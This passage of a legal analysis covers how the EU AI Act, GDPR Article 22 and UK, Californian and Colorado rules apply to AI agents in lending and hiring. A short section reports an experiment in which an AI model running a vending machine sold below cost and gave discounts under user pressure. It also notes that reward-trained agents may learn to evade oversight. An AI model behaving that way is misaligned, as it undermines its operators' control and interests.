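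The July amendment made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. The Council of the EU text refers to obligations "of providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not a company that only supplies an ordinary software tool. It therefore seems easier to fine a lender for not having an agreement than to fine a postcode service for refusing to sign one.

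### The agent finds a scoring service at run time

Suppose the lender's agent has no useful score for an applicant who recently moved to the country. It searches a directory, finds a company that scores people from their rent payments, and sends a request. The lender still deploys the agent, because it allowed the agent to search for services and use them. The scoring company is probably the deployer of its service, as in the credit-agency example, and also the provider if it developed the model.

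Nobody has signed the agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Schnurr thinks such an agreement is particularly hard to get from the provider of a web service, who may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Being free to use does not exempt a service, because the exemption requires an open-source licence, which free services usually lack.

Schnurr would exempt suppliers without a direct contract and let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, to keep high-risk duties from spreading through the market for digital services. An exclusion would not protect a supplier that already had a contract concerning the high-risk system if its marketing or other circumstances showed that it knew of and accepted the use. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr alone is responsible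 for its conclusions.

The proposal is reasonable for a search engine or a translation service. It is less convincing for a company that sells credit scores, since its product is high-risk in its own right and it should expect lenders to use it. The proposal also leaves the provider of the loan system to meet its own obligations without the supplier's help. Standard terms that the agent accepts before the call might count as a written agreement if they specified the required information and assistance. The AI Office, the Commission's body for implementing the Act, may recommend voluntary model terms. Until suitable terms exist, it is safer to let the agent call only services on an approved list.

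### A consumer's own agent applies for the loan

An applicant can also use an agent to compare offers, fill in forms and answer the lender's questions. The applicant is not a deployer, because Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional activity. Article 2(10) also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations in such cases. The company that markets the agent is its provider, but the agent would not normally be high-risk, because the Commission excludes tools that help applicants without taking part in the credit assessment.

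If the lender also uses an agent, two pieces of software may handle the whole exchange. The applicant's agent might misread a bonus as regular salary and overstate the applicant's income, and the lender's agent might accept the figure. Only the lender has a duty under Article 26 of the Act to have people oversee its side, so its staff need to know that applications may come from software.

The exclusion for personal use does not cover a sole trader who has an agent apply for a business loan. The trader is acting professionally and is therefore a deployer, though this has little effect if the agent is not high-risk. It is arguable whether looking for a job is a "non-professional activity". If a broker's agent assesses applicants' creditworthiness before sending them to a lender, it is doing more than helping them apply, and the broker may be the deployer of a high-risk system.

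### The missing guidelines on Article 25

The European Commission says in a footnote to its draft on classification that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when each part of Article 25(1) applies. Its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published either set by early December 2026.

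The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The amendment requires the guidelines to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as Article 25. The Council of the EU text sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products, but no deadline for the guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. Article 25 takes effect for lenders in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties, so lenders may have to negotiate contracts with vendors and bureaus before they know how the Commission interprets it.

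### Are the existing roles enough?

Nannini and colleagues believe that providers can apply the existing framework to agents. They say a provider should start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it passes on, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the loan agent, the inventory would include every bureau the agent can query, every kind of document it can request and every letter it can send. The people affected would include guarantors as well as applicants. The provider can then work out which laws each action triggers and which company is behind each connected system.

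They object that the earlier scholarship on fixed roles pays too little attention to product-safety rules and technical standards, which a provider needs to turn the criticism into steps towards compliance.

This argument depends on the inventory being complete before the agent starts work, which is realistic if the lender approves each service in advance. If the agent can search an open directory, the provider can record the agent's permission to search but cannot list the services it will find. For the approach to work, a company must also know that it is the provider, and a lender that has just connected a second bureau may not. Most of the standards Nannini and colleagues rely on were still working drafts when they wrote.

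*Regulating AI Agents* is more pessimistic. It describes a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread over so many companies that none of them sees the whole risk. Under the Act, a system provider or deployer is supposed to manage risks using information from its suppliers, but that information may come too late or be too general. The paper describes companies that make an agent's tools as perhaps the hardest case, because they are often providers of neither general-purpose models nor AI systems. The Act mostly leaves contracts to govern them, and the paper expresses doubt that voluntary model contract terms will be enough. As a starting point, it suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool information already collected under the Act.

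The criticism about tools applies only if the toolmaker has no regulated role. Many suppliers of databases and web services have none, but companies that supply credit-scoring or CV-screening models are themselves providers of high-risk systems. The broader criticism holds only if a lender cannot manage the risks without better information from its suppliers. A lender could find some faults on its own by running fictitious applications through the agent. These tests could show that a bureau's scores had shifted, but the lender would need the bureau to explain why.

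*Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report by the think tank The Future Society, makes a related criticism. Nannini and colleagues quote it as concluding that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nobody can test this prediction yet because most of the standards are still unpublished. The report also isn't independent support for *Regulating AI Agents*, which extends its analysis and has three authors, two of them from The Future Society.

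The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nannini and colleagues focus on what a provider has to do, while *Regulating AI Agents* focuses on whether companies have the information and technical means to do it. A lender can largely satisfy both concerns if it restricts its agent to a few bureaus and has a suitable agreement with each. If the agent is allowed to call any service it finds, the lender is still the deployer but may have no one to ask when a score looks wrong.

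## At which step does European law require a person to review the decision?

In some cases, European law requires a person to review a loan decision before it takes effect. The GDPR prohibits lenders from leaving such decisions entirely to software unless one of three exceptions applies. If one does, the lender can usually issue the decision first and have a person review it only if the applicant asks. The AI Act will require the lender to assign people to oversee its system, but not to check every application. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has also provided for human review at the borrower's request, even if a loan officer took part in the original decision.

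With an agent, it can be hard to tell which step is the decision. In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit bureau involved, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bureau can itself make an automated decision by calculating a score, even though it grants no loans. A loan officer who signs the letter may therefore be acting after the decision that the law regulates.

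### The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its provisions, give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

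The wording suggests a right that people have to claim. The CJEU interprets it as a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to process the personal data;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
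- the person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. Under all three exceptions, the lender can therefore wait for a request before having a human review the decision.

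Most lenders would probably rely on the contract exception, since consent must be free and an applicant with no alternative can hardly refuse it. This exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, interpreted that word narrowly in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). A fully automated decision is not necessary if the company could achieve the same goal by less intrusive means. A lender that grants thousands of small loans within minutes therefore has a better argument than one with 40 applications a day, which could have loan officers decide them.

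Article 22(4) prohibits automated decisions from using sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership, except under narrow conditions. This restriction matters more for agents than for older software, which reads only the fields its programmer selected. An agent that reads whole bank statements will also see payments to a clinic or a union, and the lender must keep these from influencing the result.

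### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells predictions of whether people will pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

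Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU examined whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. It considered the term "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that establishing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

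The court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have made an automated decision and so would not have to explain one to the applicant. The lender could not give the explanation either, because it generally does not know how the bureau arrived at the score.

An early commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use the scores. That reliance limits the ruling. Other national courts with a similar issue must follow the CJEU's interpretation, according to its press release, but they could find that a particular lender gives a score much less weight. The judgment does not define "strongly" or give a percentage.

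If a score counts as a decision, the bureau needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. In the law-firm commentary *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Lölfing and Boardman describe the bureau as making automated decisions when lenders rely heavily on its scores. In that case, human review by the lender alone would not fulfil the bureau's own duties.

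### The bureau, the agent or the final signature

Suppose that 1,000 applicants score below 500 and the lender's agent refuses 980 of them without involving a person. A court would probably find that the lender draws strongly on the score, so the bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates the score. The refusal can also be an automated decision by the lender, on whose behalf the agent acts, since SCHUFA does not limit the court to one automated decision.

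Now suppose the agent gives the score less weight, considers rent payments and job history, and approves 400 of the same 1,000 applicants. The bureau's calculation is probably no longer a decision under Article 22, but the lender's position is no better, because software alone still decides every case.

The bureau may not know which of these situations it is in, because its duties depend on how lenders use the score, and a lender could change that use by giving its agent new instructions. Bureaus therefore have good reason to ask lenders how they use scores and to require notice of changes.

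What a reviewer has to do differs between the three points:

- At the bureau, the reviewer has to be able to correct or withdraw the score. This might mean checking whether an unpaid debt really belongs to the applicant or whether the model has misread an unusual credit history. Someone who can only explain the number is not reviewing it. The corrected score must then reach the lender, whose agent has to assess the application again.
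- When the agent has drafted a decision, the reviewer has to examine the application and be free to approve it, refuse it or ask for more documents. If this happens before the letter goes out, and for every application, the lender's decision is not solely automated.
- At the final signature, the same examination is still possible, but only if the file remains open and the loan officer can change the outcome. An officer who checks the name, the amount and the wording of the letter has not reviewed the decision.

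A thorough review by the lender may not settle the bureau's legal position. Loan officers might read each file carefully and still refuse 97 per cent of applicants with low scores, perhaps because the scores are usually right. In SCHUFA, the court did not say whether this counts as drawing strongly on the score. The high refusal rate suggests that it does, but the officers' independent examination suggests otherwise. A lender could support its case with records of the evidence officers used and of loans they approved despite a low score.

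Some significant steps come before any draft. The CJEU's concept of a decision covers acts that affect people in many ways, so even a request for a guarantor could count as one if few applicants can meet it. A cautious lender would have a person review these requests too.

Checking a sample of refusals is not enough. If a loan officer reviews every tenth refusal, the lender may discover a fault in the agent, but the other nine refusals remain solely automated and need an exception.

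### The recruiter's shortlist

SCHUFA's reasoning extends beyond credit. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* (Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy, 2024) reports that European regulators had already indicated it might apply to employment, healthcare and housing. Hamburg's data protection commissioner was among the first to extend it to AI. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions.

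Nannini and colleagues likewise list Article 22 among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers when it screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections. If the screening model reduces 200 applicants to ten and a recruiter interviews those ten, the recruiter has not reviewed the other 190. The cut decides the outcome for those 190, so a person would have to examine their applications before the agent sends the rejections.

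The recruiter might claim that automated screening is necessary for entering into a contract. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that this might be true for a company with tens of thousands of applications for a single post. The argument is much weaker with 200 applications, because a person could read the CVs in a few days.

### What the applicant can ask to have explained

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which is summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, she received information indicating that her credit standing was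 very good.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

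If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets. If SCHUFA refused to reveal its factors and weights now, the authority or court would therefore decide whether it had to.

Under the judgment, the agent's log is useful evidence for the lender but not an adequate explanation. A chronological list of forty tool calls is the kind of detailed description that the court rejected. Telling the applicant in a short letter that "your score was too low" may also be insufficient if the agent refused the loan because it misread a payslip. The lender could say that the application would have succeeded with €150 less in monthly debt payments, but it would have to test this first. An agent that can take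 different steps on identical data might give a different answer each time, which makes such a statement harder to support than with a fixed scoring formula.

### Two reviewers, one loan

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a company also cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply automated results without any real influence on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including any information the applicant has added if the applicant asked for the review. The written power to override and the workload limit in the EDPS checklist help meet these conditions.

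For example, an applicant's payslip shows €2,600 a month, including a regular shift allowance of €400. The agent leaves out the allowance, reports an income of €2,200 and a score of 540, and recommends refusal because the instalments do not fit the budget.

Suppose a loan officer sees only the agent's summary and agrees with the recommendation because it follows from consistent figures. Even if the officer has full authority to approve the loan and 20 years' experience, this would probably not count as human review, because the agent selected what the officer saw and the officer did not consider all the relevant data. The review would be more defensible if the officer could open the documents and regularly did so.

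Another officer sees the score, its main factors and the source documents. The payslip shows the missing allowance. The factors show that the score is low mainly because of a short credit history, which the bank statements can partly make up for. This officer can correct the income, rerun the affordability model and approve the loan. The review meets the requirement on data, and the others if the officer has the necessary authority, training and time. With 90 seconds per file, even this officer would probably do little more than read the summary.

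The arrangement depends partly on the bureau, because a lender that receives only a number cannot show its officers the main factors behind it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns the applicant's right to an explanation and gives the lender no such right. The lender therefore has to obtain this information by contract or, if it is the provider of the loan system, through the agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires.

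Reviewers may also pass their work to another AI system. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. If a loan officer pastes the file into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the lender still has no human review.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The AI Act approaches the matter as product regulation. Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

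- Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. The lender's staff would need to know which bureaus the agent can query, and to notice if refusals suddenly double.
- Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a requirement of awareness, and the provider does not have to show that overseers actually resist the bias.
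- Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 means little to someone who does not know the bureau's scale or how reliable the score is for people with a short credit history.
- Under point (d), they must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. To reverse a refusal that has already gone out, the lender must reopen the application and tell the applicant.
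- Under point (e), they must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a loan agent, a safe state would presumably leave unfinished applications pending and not refuse them.

Point (d) comes closest to human review. It lets overseers intervene in any case but does not require them to examine every case. By contrast, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. The legislators did not write a similar rule for credit or hiring.

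### The deployer's staff and the right to an explanation

Article 26(2) requires the lender to assign oversight of its agent to competent, trained people with the authority to do it, and to give them the necessary support. The Act lets the lender organise its own resources, so it could put one trained team in charge of the whole system or have an officer read every file.

McClune complains that nobody specifies who the overseeing person is. The Act describes the qualities this person needs, but it does not specify a job, a level of seniority or a maximum caseload. This flexibility suits companies of different sizes. It also lets a lender appoint someone who understands the agent but whom the sales department can overrule, although that person would arguably lack the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

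Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain individual decisions, but does not require anyone to review them. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for credit and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. When asked, the deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

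The right in Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so an applicant could use it even if a loan officer had thoroughly reviewed the file. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will often apply instead for fully automated refusals. Since Article 86 depends on a system's high-risk status, credit applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

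### The new right in consumer credit

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, lets a consumer request human intervention from the creditor if the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can obtain an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express a view, and ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision on the loan. When a creditor refuses an application after an automated assessment, it must tell the consumer about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

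The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer examines the agent's draft and makes a real decision, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. The applicant can still request a review under the directive because the assessment involved software. The lender therefore needs a review procedure even if a person approves every letter.

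The directive also places the duty on the lender, who cannot meet it by referring the applicant to the bureau. If the applicant disputes the score of 540, the lender's reviewer has to reassess the applicant's creditworthiness, because repeating the score would probably not count as a review. The reviewer may need the bureau's help to do this.

The directive generally does not cover mortgages or loans above €100,000, and it does not apply to job applicants. It takes effect through national rules, which Member States had to apply from 20 November 2026. In a country that is late, a loan applicant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

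### Which rules require review of every decision?

| Rule | Review of every decision? | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1), if no exception applies | Yes, for decisions with significant effects | Real human involvement before the decision takes effect |
| GDPR Article 22(3), under the contract or consent exception | No, only on request | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision |
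| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No, only on request | An explanation and a review of the assessment and the decision |
| AI Act Article 14 | No, except for remote biometric identification | A system that people can understand, override and stop |
| AI Act Article 26(2) | No | Competent overseers with training, authority and support |
| AI Act Article 86 | No | An explanation on request, but no new decision |

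### Can limits set in advance count as oversight?

*Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow and stop a system's behaviour. It opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

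The paper stresses that these failures did not consist of a single wrong output, so overseers who look at one output at a time could miss them. For example, a loan agent might become slightly more generous to applicants who argue with it, and each approval could look reasonable on its own. An overseer would need to compare many cases to notice the pattern.

People can arguably exercise oversight before the agent starts, by limiting what it can do, and the Act partly supports this. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and allows the provider to build them in before the system reaches the market. Nannini and colleagues list restricting an agent's privileges outside the language model among the challenges specific to agents. They also warn that agents trained by reward may learn to evade oversight, which is another reason to put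 the limits in software that the agent cannot change. A minimum price in the vending machine's till would have prevented sales below cost, however persuasive the employees were.

This reply works well for actions that a simple rule can describe. A lender can cap the size of loans or block refusals that haven't been approved. A rule that makes the agent weigh a short credit history fairly is much harder to write, so the lender would still need to monitor results.

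Limits set in advance can be part of the oversight that the AI Act requires, but they do not make an individual loan decision any less automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A manager who sets a cut-off in January has not examined an applicant who falls below it in June. People also created SCHUFA's statistical procedures, and the CJEU still treated each score as the result of solely automated processing.

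### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 in November 2025. The proposal belongs to a part of the Digital Omnibus package separate from the AI Act amendment already in force. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. For the lender with 40 applications a day, the change would remove the main objection to letting the agent decide alone.

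The Member States appear less willing to change Article 22. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a first compromise text in the Council seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the position's main changes to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22, which is consistent with EDRi's account but does not confirm it.

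Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has a position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects this in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply to lenders that use agents.

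## How do the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore require human review?

None of these three countries generally requires a person to review every loan or hiring decision. The United Kingdom lets companies automate most such decisions if they offer safeguards, including human intervention on request. In the United States, California and Colorado have their own rules on automated decisions, while federal credit law requires a lender to give reasons for a refusal but not to have a person review it. Singapore recommends checkpoints for human approval but does not require them.

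### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the EU's Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after Brexit. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A company no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions before it lets software decide alone, but it still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it would for any other processing.

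The new articles apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and are made with "no meaningful human involvement". The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties cover decisions taken "by or on behalf of" the controller, so the lender cannot avoid them by having an agent decide.

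Two restrictions remain. A company can base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or under narrow conditions that involve a substantial public interest. The law also rules out solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes it approves in advance.

The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never did. For a lender, human involvement has to be meaningful, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

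### What counts as involvement for the regulator

The Information Commission's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance from March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a human reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
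- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision before the company applies it to the person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The ICO also wants companies to record what the human did.

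One of the ICO's examples is close to the lender's case. A bank's system profiles customers and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit, and a person reviews a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement. Review on request is one of the safeguards for automated decisions, so offering it does not stop a decision from counting as automated.

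The guidance excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A lender's automatic refusal of anyone under 18 would probably qualify for this exception. A cut-off score of 500 is harder to fit into it, even though a manager chose the number, because producing the score involves evaluating the applicant's personal data. The lender's conventional program would therefore probably fall under the new articles, as its agent would.

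It is less clear whether a credit bureau makes a decision when it calculates the score. Under the SCHUFA judgment it can, but British courts do not have to follow that judgment. However, the ICO interprets "decision" broadly to include any conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what others do, so a score that lenders almost always follow could count.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes two options for employers when recruiting. They can involve people meaningfully in the decision, in which case the new articles do not apply, or they can automate it and provide the safeguards. The recruiter whose screening model cuts 200 applicants to ten could lawfully use software to reject the other 190, but would have to tell them about the automated decision and let them contest it.

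Many companies do not seem to have made this choice deliberately. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft that accompanies the guidance, mentions evidence that companies implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, an article for employers, quotes a finding that recruitment will need a wider range of safeguards than the evidence suggests employers have.

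None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In mid-November, the regulator still listed its products on the subject as forthcoming.

### When an agent stands between British staff and the model

The law makes no exception for agents. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, says that an agent has no legal standing of its own and that the organisation using it remains responsible for how it handles personal data. An organisation may not control everything its agent does, but it decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept.

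The report also explains why meaningful human involvement is harder with an agent. An agent takes more actions and makes more decisions to reach a goal, which could leave a person fewer opportunities to intervene and correct something. An error can also spread from one stage of a decision to the next. If an agent misreads a payslip, for example, the final summary can be wrong even though its figures all agree. Splitting the work among specialised agents may improve accuracy, but it can make it harder to tell where the decision was made.

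The ICO adds that organisations may come to rely on supervisor agents, because it is unclear whether people can monitor a growing number of agents. A supervisor agent might catch the misread payslip, but it would not count as the human involvement that Article 22A refers to.

An agent can also bring a lender under the stricter rule on sensitive data without anyone intending it. The ICO warns that agents may infer such data while pursuing an open-ended goal. For example, an agent might use regular payments to a fertility clinic to predict that an applicant's income will fall. The decision would then rest partly on health data, and the lender would probably meet none of the conditions for automating it.

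British regulators have published several documents on agents this autumn, which differ in subject and legal weight. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)'s *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces a joint statement of 30 October by its four members: the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The statement covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, so in the loan example it is more relevant to the applicant's agent than to the lender's. An earlier DRCF paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), carries a warning not to take it as an indication of policy.

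The ICO's advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, contains the clearest recent statement on organisations that deploy agents. The regulator says that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agentic system run its campaigns, and that more automation calls for appropriate understanding and oversight. This reasoning is not specific to advertising. The CMA has taken a similar position in consumer protection. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) quotes CMA research as stating that greater autonomy in agents "also brings greater responsibility".

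More specific rules may follow. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a document in which the ICO set out its current interpretation of the law for agents and asked companies how they deal with it. Automated decisions are one of the document's six themes, and the ICO will use the answers in developing the statutory code. The document is not binding, but the ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law. Lenders also have to consider their financial regulator, the FCA, which published its expectations for firms that develop or deploy agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 23 November.

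### How the test can reward a token reviewer

The British safeguards apply only if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a lender benefits from being able to say that there was some. Suppose that the lender's agent recommends 400 refusals a month. The lender has three options:

- A loan officer examines each file for 20 minutes. This takes about 133 hours a month, and the safeguards do not apply.
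- The agent refuses on its own and the lender provides the safeguards. If one in ten applicants asks for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, this takes about 13 hours, plus the work of informing everyone.
- An officer spends 90 seconds on each summary and clicks "agree". This takes ten hours, and the lender claims that the safeguards do not apply.

The figures are invented, but their order is plausible. The last option is the cheapest and gives applicants the least protection. In the earlier example, the agent left a regular shift allowance out of the applicant's reported income. Under the second option, the lender has to tell her that software made the decision, and she can send in her payslip and ask a person to look at it. Under the third, she receives an ordinary refusal. She may have other ways to complain, but the lender will say that Article 22C does not entitle her to a review.

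Under the ICO's criteria, the lender would be wrong, because an officer who reads only a summary has not taken the relevant data into account. This would be hard to detect, because the safeguards that the lender leaves out include the notice that would prompt the applicant to ask questions, and the lender holds the records of what the officer did. A regulator could request those records, which would show that 400 reviews took ten hours, but it would first need a reason to do so.

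A narrower definition of involvement would only partly help. Fewer token reviewers would pass a stricter test, but a lender would still gain by appearing to pass it. That incentive would disappear if applicants had the same rights whether or not a person took part, as with the EU's new right in consumer credit.

### California: a reviewer who understands, analyses and can change the result

California's rules on automated decision-making technology have a similar trigger. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on lending and employment. The state's privacy agency adopted the rules in September 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

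Technology substantially replaces a human decision if the business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A senior loan officer who never opens the file does not count, because they have not done the analysis. Nor does a well-trained junior who may only forward objections, because they lack the authority to make or change the decision.

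If no such person takes part, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Another is for some hiring systems, if they work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. The recruiter may therefore be able to use software to reject 190 people without offering an opt-out or an appeal.

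An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. The agency dropped that provision during the rulemaking. This made the rules easier for businesses to apply, but it also made the presence of a reviewer matter much more legally. A lender or recruiter with a token reviewer therefore has much the same incentive in California as in Britain.

When an agent works between the scoring model and the reviewer, it matters which output the reviewer analyses. The scoring model produces a number, and the agent produces a draft with reasons. A reviewer who studies only the draft has arguably analysed the agent's output but not the "other relevant information", such as the payslip that the agent misread. It is safer to give the reviewer the documents and the score as well as the draft.

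These rules may affect the lender less than they appear to, though. The California statute exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, and that Act covers most of what consumers give a lender when they apply for a personal loan. The statute also largely exempts credit bureaus' reporting activities, which fall under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The recruiter has no comparable exemption.

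### Colorado: review after an adverse decision

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. It would have required deployers to offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189. When the governor signed the bill, it was due to apply from 1 January 2027.

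The new law appears to avoid part of the problem with token reviewers because it covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision. A lender using such technology is still covered if an officer signs the final decision. After an adverse outcome, the company that used the technology must explain the technology's role in the decision. The affected person can ask for correction of wrong personal data and for meaningful human review by someone with the authority to change the result.

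The right to review applies only as far as review is commercially reasonable, which could weaken it. A lender could argue that 20 minutes of an officer's time costs more than the lender earns on a $300 loan. The argument is less persuasive for a larger loan or a job application, or when the lender's own agent has already assembled the file.

Using an agent makes little difference to whether the Colorado law applies. A score that leads the agent to refuse an applicant materially influences the decision, and so does the agent's own recommendation. But using an agent makes the explanation harder to write, because the company has to describe the role of a chain of systems, each using the previous one's output.

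### Federal credit law: reasons without a reviewer

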